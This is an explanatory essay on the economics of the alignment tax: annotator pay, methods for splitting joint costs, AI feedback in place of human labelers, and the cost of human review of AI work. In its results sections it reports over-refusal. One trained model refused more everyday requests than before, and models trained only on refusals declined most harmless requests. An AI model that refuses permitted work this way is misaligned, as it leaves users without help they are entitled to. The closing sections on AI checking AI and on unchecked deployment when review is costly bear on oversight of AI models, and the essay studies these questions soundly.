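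Any money developers owe these writers would not be a cost of alignment, because nobody wrote the text to guide or judge a model's behavior, and an unaligned model of equal ability would need it too. Paying for the text could make the alignment tax look smaller as a percentage. If the sample project's developer owed writers $10 billion, its model would cost $11 billion before alignment, and $62 million of alignment work would be 0.6% of that instead of 6.2%.

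### The sample project at different wages

The sample project's developer pays $12 an hour for annotation, of which workers receive $8 and the vendor keeps $4. Annotators therefore earn $4 million for 500,000 paid hours, and everything else in the $60 million project costs $56 million. The table varies only the value of the annotators' time and adds $1 million for user ratings to every row after the first.

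| Value of annotators' time | Annotators | User ratings | Whole project | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours only, at $8 | $4.0m | | $60.0m | 6.0% |
| All 625,000 hours, at $1.01 | $0.6m | $1.0m | $57.6m | 5.8% |
| All 625,000 hours, at $8 | $5.0m | $1.0m | $62.0m | 6.2% |
| All 625,000 hours, at $20 | $12.5m | $1.0m | $69.5m | 7.0% |

The second row uses Egypt's average hourly rate as the annotators' opportunity cost and gives a lower tax than the developer's own accounts, even though it includes unpaid hours and user ratings. Counting more work doesn't necessarily raise the figure, because people whose other options pay little give up little money when they spend an hour annotating.

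The table also leaves out unpaid work by experts, which could be worth more than the annotators' unpaid work. If experts worked one unpaid hour for every four paid, as the annotators do here, they would add 15,000 hours to their 60,000 paid hours. At $100 an hour, this time would be worth $1.5 million, compared with $1 million for the annotators' 125,000 unpaid hours at $8 an hour.

### Whether a low wage is a cost of alignment

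The main objection to this view is that a low wage is an injustice to workers but not a cost of alignment. If a tailor deserved better pay, that doesn't change what the shirt cost to make. On this argument, an accountant who enters $20 for an hour of work that was paid at $8 records a moral judgment as an expense.

The objection is right about the developer's cost, which remains $60 million no matter how badly the annotators fare. Society's cost is a separate quantity that consists of everything people give up so that the work can happen, whoever bears the loss.

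Even as a cost to society, most of the increase from 6.2% to 7.0% is hard to defend. Raising annotators' pay from $8 to $20 an hour would transfer $6 million from the developer to the annotators for the same 500,000 hours of work. The $20 rate would measure society's cost only if the annotators could have produced $20 worth of something else in an hour. That may be true of some. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad, which suggests that nationality can hold down earnings more than ability does. For most annotators, though, the $20 is better understood as a standard of fair pay, or as the price of hiring in a richer country.

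Unpaid hours are different because people use up that time whether or not anyone pays for it, so they belong in society's cost at whatever the time was worth to the workers. The $4 million in wages already comes to $6.40 for each of the 625,000 hours, so an annotator who could earn only $5 elsewhere is still better off taking the job. This affects who gains from the arrangement but doesn't reduce the number of hours that alignment required. Trauma from disturbing material is also a loss to society, because no one else gains what the worker loses.

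New laws could move some of these costs into developers' accounts. On June 12, 2026, the ILO's member states adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work, including on pay, health and safety. It covers data work, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, and it applies to contractors as well as employees. Countries still have to ratify the convention and write it into their own laws, according to DLA Piper's *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*. If those laws made platforms pay for training and waiting, and vendors kept their usual share, the sample project's 125,000 unpaid hours would cost its developer $1.5 million. Its alignment tax would rise from 6% to 6.15% with no change in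 the hours worked.

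## Which human work belongs to alignment and which to capability

Existing totals that include human work count all of it as an alignment cost. But when a doctor marks down a chatbot's answer for giving the wrong dose, the model becomes both safer and better at medicine, and the developer pays for her time only once. Accountants call an expense that serves two purposes a joint cost. How much of it to count as alignment depends on what the developer would have built otherwise.

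### The unaligned system in the comparison

LessWrong's reference entry measures the alignment tax against "an unaligned alternative", but more than one model fits that description. If the alternative is the pretrained model, every hour of annotation is an extra cost. If it is a model that people have trained to be as useful as possible, with no attention to safety, only the hours spent teaching such things as refusing dangerous requests are extra.

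Leike compared InstructGPT with the pretrained model and counted all the human feedback as a development cost. This fits a broad definition of alignment, because a model that ignores instructions isn't doing what its users intend. But in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he also calls the tax on usability "quite significantly negative", meaning a large benefit, because pretrained models are so hard to work with. He thought most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI spent far more compute on each of the pretrained model's answers. Anyone who counts all the feedback as a cost of alignment should therefore count the more useful product as a benefit.

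Others count only work that a developer would not have done for commercial reasons. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, would leave out any alignment method that pays for itself in capability, provided the gain is cost-effective. Suppose a developer spends $5m on human rankings, and they improve a model as much as $3m of extra compute would have. The rankings then carry an alignment tax of $2m, even though they made the product better.

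A weakness of the commercial test is that its answer changes with the market. A hospital won't buy a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, so a developer that wants hospitals as customers has a commercial reason to pay for safety work. As customers become more demanding, the measured alignment tax falls, even though the same people do the same work.

Both comparisons concern a product that a company might sell today. Another commenter on the post pointed out that people also use "alignment tax" for the difference in difficulty between building safe and dangerous versions of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. The sample project's figures don't measure that difference. Even if alignment work makes today's chatbots more useful, a reckless project could still build something dangerous more easily than a careful one could build something safe.

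### Three ways to split $20 million

The sample project spent $20m on outside labor for annotation, expert work and red-teaming. Suppose the work needed for alignment alone would have cost $14m, and the work needed for capability alone $16m. This could happen if $10m of the work, such as rating everyday answers, was needed for both purposes, $4m served only alignment, and $6m served only capability.

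Engineers who build dams and waterworks have also had to divide shared costs. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) describes three towns that could build separate water supplies for $6.5m, $4.2m and $1.5m a year, or a joint one for $10.6m. The joint supply saves $1.6m a year, but the towns have to agree on how much each pays. Three of the possible rules for dividing the cost carry over directly to alignment.

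The added-cost rule charges alignment the amount it added to the total cost, which is $20m − $16m = $4m. The stand-alone rule charges what alignment would have cost by itself, which is $14m. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages the cost alignment adds over the possible orders of adding the two purposes. Alignment adds $14m if it comes first and $4m if it comes after capability, so its share is $9m.

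| Rule | Alignment | Capability | Sum of the two | Total alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | $4m | $6m | $10m | 4.4% |
| Stand-alone cost | $14m | $16m | $30m | 5.4% |
| Shapley value | $9m | $11m | $20m | 4.9% |

The last column adds the project's $20m of compute and $20m of staff costs to alignment's share. Only the Shapley value divides the bill exactly. Charging each purpose only its added cost would leave half the bill unpaid, and charging each its stand-alone cost would collect $10m too much.

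Young and colleagues treat added cost as the least that anyone should pay and stand-alone cost as the most. In their example, the second town's added cost is $2.6m and its stand-alone cost is $4.2m. If it paid less than $2.6m, the other towns would be subsidizing it, and if it paid more than $4.2m, it would save money by building its own supply. The Shapley value gives it a share of about $3.5m.

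Added cost is closest to the usual meaning of the alignment tax, because it assumes that the developer would have paid for the capability anyway. Stand-alone cost would matter to a charity that wanted a safe model but had no use for the extra capability, because the charity would have to pay for the shared work too. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a budget inside a company. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls proposing in 1962 that firms could use Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions when their divisions make separate decisions.

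The table assumes that the compute and staff served only alignment, which raises its estimates. If those costs were split between alignment and capability in the same proportions as the outside labor, alignment's share of the whole $60m would be 20%, 70% or 45%, and the total tax would be 1.2%, 4.2% or 2.7%. Deciding which costs to split can therefore matter more than choosing a rule for splitting them.

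### Whether alignment can pay for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can make a system more capable, so developers would want it even if they cared only about performance. Its main example is that GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned than the pretrained model behind it.

Several commenters thought this example proved little. One said that "useful" and "aligned" are nearly the same measure here, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. Another pointed out that GPT-4's training taught the model to answer questions, which made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and also to refuse dangerous requests, which made it safer and slightly less useful. A third doubted that capability would suffer if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm.

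The joint-cost framework supports the third commenter's view that the tax can't fall below zero. Young and colleagues define the cost of any purpose as the cost of the cheapest way to achieve it. Suppose a developer could get capability without alignment for $16m, or both together for $15m, with no refusals that put customers off. Buying both would then be the cheaper way to get capability, so capability would cost $15m. Alignment's added cost would be zero, not −$1m.

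A tax can still be negative compared with what developers actually do, because they don't always know the cheapest method. The post predicts such a case, in which someone invents a safety technique that improves capability so much that every developer has to adopt it to compete. The tax would be negative when the technique was new and zero once everyone used it.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a technique in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two models with the same amount of compute. One learned only from OpenAI's standard data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three.

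The model also became more capable. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. It also gained in competition mathematics and instruction following, but those samples were too small to tell whether the gains were real. One drawback customers would notice is that the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%.

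This is much better evidence than the comparison of GPT-4 with its pretrained version, because both models had already learned to be useful assistants. It also partly meets the demand for cost-effectiveness, because using the same compute on standard data produced a less capable model. But standard data may not have been the best alternative, since a developer that wanted only programming skill could have replaced the same 5% with more programming problems.

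Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten tests of alignment and health, while the model trained with the original rewards improved on seven. The alignment gains therefore came from the criteria for a good answer, not from the conversations. The source of the capability gains is less clear, because the table of capability scores compares only the original two models.

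The experiment held compute constant but not human work. A language model wrote the conversations, but people had to choose the 15 traits and 12 subject areas and decide what counted as good behavior. A technique can therefore have a negative performance tax and still increase labor costs.

### What separate datasets show

Some developers collect safety data separately from other data, which should make the shares easier to estimate. The fullest account, though now old, is *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which reports that Meta's annotators wrote 27,540 example answers and made 1,418,091 comparisons between pairs of answers. For helpfulness, Meta instructed them to choose the answer that better met the user's request. For safety, it instructed them to write a prompt meant to provoke bad behavior and then choose the safer answer.

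Meta also trained six versions of the model on about 0.9 million samples of helpfulness data, varying the amount of safety data from none to about 0.1 million samples. As the safety data increased, safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. A developer that wanted only helpfulness could have left out the safety data, so the price of those 0.1 million samples is a reasonable estimate of how much safety added to the cost of annotation.

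The two kinds of data were still partly a joint cost. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but gave each some of the other's data. Mixing 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training helped it choose between two safe answers. The helpfulness model picked the answer that people preferred in 62.8% of safety comparisons, compared with 64.5% for the safety model. Some of the helpfulness model's accuracy came from its safety training data, but much of what makes an answer helpful may also make it safe.

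Stand-alone cost is harder to estimate, because safety data alone produces a poor model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes five models trained only on refusals. Within 30 training steps, all five refused more than 80% of harmless requests. When 95% of the training examples were instead harmless requests with helpful answers, one of the models, ALLaM, refused 92.4% of harmful requests and only 17.7% of harmless ones. A developer that cared only about safety would therefore still need those 19 ordinary examples for every refusal.

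Combining alignment and capability training also creates extra work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian Portuguese model, learned safety from 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, mixed with general data. Its developers needed three rounds of training to find a good balance, then six more to test how much general data to include. A developer that wanted only capability would not have needed any of these rounds.

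Newer reports that count safety data separately give very different figures for its share of the total. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counts the data for its two reward models, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describe the examples that their models learned to imitate.

| Model | Safety data | Other data | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, in the experiment | about 0.1m samples | about 0.9m samples | 10% |
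| DeepSeek-R1 | 106,000 labeled answers | 66,000 pairs of answers | 62% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 4,000 examples | 1.6m examples of conversation with tools and instruction following | 0.2% |
| A.X K2 | 80m tokens (pieces of words) | the rest of the fine-tuning data | at most 0.14% |

These shares are a poor measure of human work. DeepSeek used a model to judge the 66,000 pairs, and it describes the safety labels without saying whether people or a model assigned them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* took its safety examples from an earlier Nvidia model, whose prompts came from four existing collections. For the related *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers to such prompts and other models screened them for safety. In both cases, people had already written or collected the prompts elsewhere.

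Even when people do the labeling, safety's share of the examples can be far from its share of the cost. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), expert annotators labeled the safety comparisons. Suppose safety makes up 10% of comparisons, as in the Llama 2 experiment, and every comparison takes the same time. If experts paid $150 an hour label the safety comparisons and annotators paid $12 an hour label the rest, safety accounts for 58% of the labeling cost.

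Outsiders need figures for hours and pay as well as counts, and these have always been hard to get. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) scored developers on 100 questions, including whether they disclosed the wages they paid for data labor. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in about six months, but developers remained secretive about data labor, among other subjects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that some companies were disclosing less than before. For example, OpenAI no longer named its compute provider, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its data. Of the six companies scored in all three years, the two with the highest scores in 2023 had the lowest in 2025.

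### How easily a developer could change the result

All three rules use estimates for at least one project that never took place, so a developer can change the result by changing an estimate. The table shows alignment's share of the sample project's outside labor after changes to some of these estimates, made one at a time.

| Change | Added cost | Stand-alone cost | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
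| None | $4m | $14m | $9m |
| Developer says capability alone would have cost $19m | $1m | $14m | $7.5m |
| Developer says alignment alone would have cost $18m | $4m | $18m | $11m |
| The joint project runs $2m over budget | $6m | $14m | $10m |
| Developer lists coding and writing as separate purposes | $4m | $14m | $7.3m |

Added cost is vulnerable to the claim that the developer would have done nearly everything anyway. Stand-alone cost is vulnerable to an inflated plan for a project that nobody intended to carry out. The Shapley value moves by only 50 cents for each dollar of error in either estimate, but a developer can distort both. (It can also relabel product work as safety work, which affects any of the rules.)

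The last row shows a weakness of the Shapley value alone. It divides the $10m of shared work equally among the purposes, so listing three instead of two reduces alignment's part of it from $5m to $3.3m. Splitting alignment into honesty and refusals would instead raise its total to $10.7m. Young and colleagues had a similar problem with a Swedish water project for 18 municipalities. Costing all 262,143 combinations was impractical, so they sorted the municipalities into six groups and noted that this could change what each one paid. Under the Shapley value, three neighboring groups would also have paid 430,000 kronor more than for a supply of their own. Such an overcharge can't happen with just two purposes, as long as the joint project costs no more than two separate ones.

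Added cost is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check. An auditor with access to the data could repeat Meta's experiment by training a model without the safety data, testing whether it was equally capable, and looking up what the omitted data had cost. Checking stand-alone cost means designing the cheapest project that would produce a safe model and nothing more, and checking the Shapley value requires doing both. With published data, anyone could run the experiments, but they might not be able to find the prices. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, list the instruction data for Olmo 3, but they replaced answers from older models with answers from GPT-4.1, so readers can infer little about the human work from the number of examples.

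Young and colleagues concede that the definition of the costs is "always somewhat arbitrary in practice". The Swedish municipalities divided their costs by population, which anyone could look up. A developer could likewise divide its bill by the number of examples or by hours worked, which an auditor could check. But a simple measure can give a share outside the reasonable range. At Llama 2's proportion of 10%, alignment's share of the sample project's $20m bill would be $2m, half of the $4m it added. The population rule had the same fault, charging two of the six Swedish groups more than they would have paid on their own.

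## Whether AI reviewers can replace scarce human ones

The sample project spends $40m on human work, some of which AI models can already do. Some people expect models to take over nearly all of it, so cheaply that human labor becomes a negligible part of the cost of alignment. A figure that counts only compute would then be about right. Others expect models to take over the easy work and leave developers dependent on a few experts who can judge the rest. Wages would then understate the cost of expert judgment, because whole projects would have to wait for it.

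### How AI feedback works

AI feedback consists of ratings or criticism that a model produces in place of a person. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave an early account of how to train a model on it, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They showed a language model a Reddit post and two summaries of it, with instructions on what makes a good summary. The model wrote out its reasoning and then answered "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, so a label could be 60% for one summary and 40% for the other. Models tend to favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked again with the summaries swapped and averaged the results. The rest of the process was the same as with human rankings.

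The process still took a lot of human work. People wrote the instructions, which defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and the wording affected the results. Labels from a basic prompt agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a more detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning. Human evaluators preferred the summaries from the detailed version in 59% of comparisons. The researchers could measure the labels' agreement with human preferences only because people had already ranked summaries for an earlier project. The researchers also read a dozen examples before choosing the final version of each model, and three human raters judged each of about 2,000 test cases.

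Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, relies even more on written principles. People write the principles, and a model uses them to judge answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labels as a proxy for human preferences. The labels' usefulness depends on how well they match those preferences and how their errors affect the model trained on them. Many developers therefore still use some human supervision to check quality.

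People also settle disagreements about what the right answer is. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), two experienced annotators separately labeled 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews. They discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines when the same kind of disagreement recurred, such as how to treat job titles. A model can apply such a rule once somebody has made it. Human labels are not always better, though. Two students in the same study misread the guidelines and marked every topic a review didn't mention as neutral.

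### Prices and quality on simple tasks

AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to a baseline model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. In the harmlessness test, evaluators judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. Combining both kinds of feedback on summaries was no better than using human feedback alone, which suggests the AI labels replaced human ones without adding new information.

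Lee and colleagues estimated from list prices that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's charge of about 11 cents per 50 words and the AI figure on GPT-4's rates, although the AI labels in their experiments came from Google's PaLM 2. They left out the costs of training annotators, paying experts and setting up the AI labeling.

More recently, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared crowdworkers with GPT-5.2 on labeling German TikTok comments for hostility toward immigrants. Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 comments for $416. GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 for $28, after another model had picked out comments about immigration for $6. The crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 both judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

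The researchers then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labeled. Three of the four scored higher with all of GPT-5.2's labels than with the 3,800 human labels available for training. The largest gain was from 0.726 to 0.771, where 1 is perfect. The fourth fell from 0.740 to 0.718.

Hakimi and colleagues estimate that the human training labels cost $316, about ten times as much as GPT-5.2's. This probably overstates the difference, because they divided the $416 evenly among the comments even though each training comment had one human label and each test comment had three or six. Dividing the pay in each phase by the number of labels gives about $165 for the training comments, or about six times the cost of GPT-5.2's labels.

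The other $250 paid for the test comments, which a developer would need with either approach to find out whether the classifier worked. With the test comments included, the AI approach cost about $285 and the human approach $416, so using AI saved just under a third. The percentage saved would be larger in a bigger project, because the test set doesn't have to grow as fast as the training set.

These tasks are a weak guide to the oversight of the most capable models. The crowdworkers made 8,150 judgments in about 26 paid hours, or one every 11 seconds, so the study shows that a model can replace people who make quick judgments that other people can easily check. Reviewing a long proof or security software may take days, and there may be no reliable set of correct answers to compare the review with. Even for TikTok comments, people had to design the task well. In a pilot with a single broad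 question, the crowdworkers agreed with each other only slightly more than by chance, so the researchers split the question in two. The split question also produced better classifiers when they were trained on only 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels. The cost comparison leaves out this design work.

In the sample project, AI labels would replace most of the human hours but only a small share of the spending on human labor. The next table assumes that AI can do each kind of work as well as humans at a tenth of the price.

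| Work that AI does | Total cost | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60.0m | 6.0% |
| Annotation | $54.6m | 5.5% |
| Annotation and expert work | $46.5m | 4.7% |
| All outside work | $42.0m | 4.2% |
| All outside work and staff | $24.0m | 2.4% |

Replacing human annotators with AI lowers the alignment tax by only about half a percentage point. Human labor becomes a negligible part of the cost only if AI also does the work of experts and permanent staff.

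Some evidence suggests that AI can reduce staff time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 to help them make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. But a program's running time is easy to measure, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of oversight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model.

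### What cheaper compute does to the human share

Compute will probably keep getting cheaper relative to skilled labor. The effect on the human share of costs depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a developer replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is s, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads the developer to use about s% more compute per hour of labor. When s is 0, the developer always needs compute and labor in the same proportion, as a taxi company needs one driver for each taxi on the road, and when s is high, the two are nearly interchangeable.

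Let w be the wage, r the price of compute, H the hours of labor and K the amount of compute. A developer that minimizes its costs chooses

K/H = a(w/r)ˢ,

where a is a constant. The ratio of human spending to compute spending is therefore

wH/(rK) = (1/a)(w/r)¹⁻ˢ.

If compute becomes ten times cheaper, this ratio is multiplied by 10¹⁻ˢ. The table shows what the same work would then cost for a project that originally cost $100m, including $10m for people.

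| Elasticity | Human share | Human spending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | $10.0m | $19.0m |
| 0.5 | 26% | $3.8m | $14.8m |
| 1 | 10% | $1.3m | $12.6m |
| 2 | 1% | $0.1m | $11.0m |

Human spending can fall even as its share of the total rises. At s = 0.5, the share rises from 10% to 26%, but human spending falls by more than half because the developer uses cheap compute in place of some human work. If wages rose tenfold and the price of compute stayed the same, the human share would also reach 26%, but human spending would rise to $38m. The scarcity argument therefore holds only if elasticity is low and either wages or the need for oversight rises.

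High pay for experts doesn't prove that their share of the cost is rising. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a whole economy with an elasticity of 2 between labor and AI, and finds that more AI raises wages but lowers labor's share of income. The $400 an hour that recruiters advertise for some attorneys is consistent with both sides' predictions.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research by measuring how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The first estimate was 2.58. At that elasticity, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would reduce a 10% human share of costs to 0.3%.

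Their second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The resulting elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual operations became much cheaper over the period, but the models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to labor. Labor's share of spending fell under both versions. The 53% in the table would apply to the second version only if experiments themselves became ten times cheaper, rather than more expensive as they did over this period.

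The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, and their employee counts include people outside research. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that research may have used several times as much compute as final training runs. An error that stayed constant over the years would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio of research to training compute could.

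The bigger problem for a study of oversight is that the elasticity measures how human thinking trades off against experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so their data contain no evidence on whether an AI reviewer can replace a human one. For the future, they assume an AI that is a perfect substitute for human researchers.

An elasticity may vary even when the technology stays the same. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that the same technology can replace workers in one firm and complement them in another, depending on how each firm organizes its tasks. GPT-5.2 was a better substitute for the crowdworkers when the researchers asked it two narrow questions instead of one broad one.

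### Reviewing longer tasks

Suppose an expert can check an AI's work on a task in a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. At $150 an hour, checking a one-hour task costs $15 and checking a 27-hour task costs $405. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. The longest was 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

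Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for another year, checking a task at the limit of a model's ability would cost about $4,000, but checking would still cost $15 per hour of work. Longer tasks raise a developer's total review bill only if AI does more work overall or checking takes more time per hour of work.

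By definition, a model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon. An expert therefore has to check an average of two 27-hour attempts for each success, at a cost of $810. This is still much less than the $4,050 it would cost to have a person do the work. In general, if checking takes a fraction f of the task's time and the model succeeds with probability p, human review of each success costs

f/p

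times as much as human work would. At p = 0.5, checking that took half as long as the task would cancel out the whole saving, even if the AI were free.

People can also become a bottleneck while remaining a small part of the cost. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, and that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent compute a day. A reviewer who works eight hours at $150 an hour costs $1,200, or about 5% of that, but may be unable to check everything the compute produces. Both sides of the dispute could be partly right, one about how much of the spending goes to people and the other about what limits the work.

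The time horizons behind these calculations are uncertain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that researchers have often guessed how long people would take on the longest tasks. On METR's earlier tests, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Review at the limit of its ability would therefore cost from $80 to $990.

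*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time was much more reliable than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in human task times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting the 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

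Task length is also an imperfect guide to how likely a model is to make a mistake. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A developer that set review time in proportion to task length would spend 15 times as long reviewing the longest of these tasks as the shortest, even though the risk of failure differs little.

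Everyday work may be quite different from METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolations gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while his central estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes. At the same review cost of $15 per hour of work, checking a 12-minute task would cost $3. Dividing a 27-hour job into such tasks would keep the total review cost at $405 but require 135 separate checks.

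Measuring long tasks properly requires expensive human work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1m. If checking an AI's attempt took a tenth as long as the task and cost $150 an hour, checking one attempt at each task would cost only $24,000.

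METR tested models on two tasks central to oversight, designing tests and judging arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, and cautions that other tasks may not have seen the same acceleration. METR's results describe November 2026 and may not hold for long, because models are still improving at tasks that are hard to score.

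### The economics of checking AI's work

The best-developed version of the scarcity argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of doing a task with AI falls as compute and knowledge grow, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time and experience. They write the cost of checking as

w(S) × t/S,

where S is the reviewer's experience, w(S) is the pay that this experience commands, and t is the time it takes for the true outcome to become known. A programmer learns almost immediately whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good bet.

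More experienced reviewers can anticipate outcomes sooner, but they don't always cost less. Suppose t is 10 hours. A reviewer with an experience of 1 who charges $150 an hour costs $1,500. One with an experience of 2 needs half the time but might charge $400 an hour, which comes to $2,000. Catalini and colleagues warn that pay may rise faster than speed. If checking then costs more than a firm is willing to spend, the firm has an incentive to use the AI's work unchecked.

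They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs removes much of their training. Simulated practice could replace some of it. Experts' corrections can also be used to train the models that replace them.

Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and don't estimate how quickly any of this will happen. Their formula may overstate the cost of a slow outcome. An investor who waits three years for a result can do other work in the meantime, so the check doesn't cost three years of pay. They include the wait because the reviewer remains responsible for any undiscovered mistake, but that responsibility need not cost as much as the reviewer's full wage. They also assume an elasticity of substitution of one between work that computers can measure and the human work of steering and checking it. This assumption fixes each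 kind of work's share of spending, so the model can't be used to predict whether the human share will rise or fall.

Their warning about using AI to check AI has some experimental support. If two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 faults, they will both miss about one if their mistakes are independent, but all 10 if they have the same blind spots. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 labeled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 49 and 55 percentage points. Using one to check the other would have confirmed many of these mistakes. But the two models differed widely on some comments that used metaphors, so a second model would have been useful there.

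### The cost of waiting for reviewers

Slow review can cost more than the reviewers do. Suppose it delays the sample project's release by three weeks, and the developer loses $10m in profit each week. The developer doesn't spend this $30m, so the full expense remains $60m. Including the opportunity cost raises the total to $90m and the alignment tax from 6% to 9%.

In this situation, an expert's wage is a poor measure of the value of an extra hour. If the delay is caused by ten people working 40 hours a week at $150 an hour, they earn $180,000 over the three weeks. Releasing the model a week earlier would be worth $10m, enough to pay for 66,667 expert hours, more than the whole project uses. The developer should be willing to pay far above the usual rate for anyone who can shorten the delay. More people may not help, though, if few are qualified or a trial has to run for a fixed time.

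The $10m a week is an upper estimate for many projects. It is right if a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, because each week of delay is then a week of lost sales. If the whole sales period moves back by three weeks, the developer loses only three weeks' return on the revenue. For a model that earns $10m a week for a year, at a 10% annual return, that loss is about $3m and raises the tax only to 6.3%. The delay costs nothing if engineers need the same three weeks to prepare the servers.

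AI reviewers can save money by being fast even if they don't replace anyone. If they screened the evidence and cut the delay from three weeks to one, they would save up to $20m, as much as the sample project spends on all its outside labor.

### Keeping human review for grave risks

Developers don't have to check everything with the same care. A common reply to the scarcity argument is that they can reserve expensive review for the few tasks that could do serious harm. Checking is worthwhile if

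p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability of a serious fault, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of the check. With a 1% chance of a fault and an 80% chance of catching it, a $405 check is worthwhile if the loss would exceed about $51,000. Few changes to a website's design would qualify, but changes to the software that monitors a developer's own models might.

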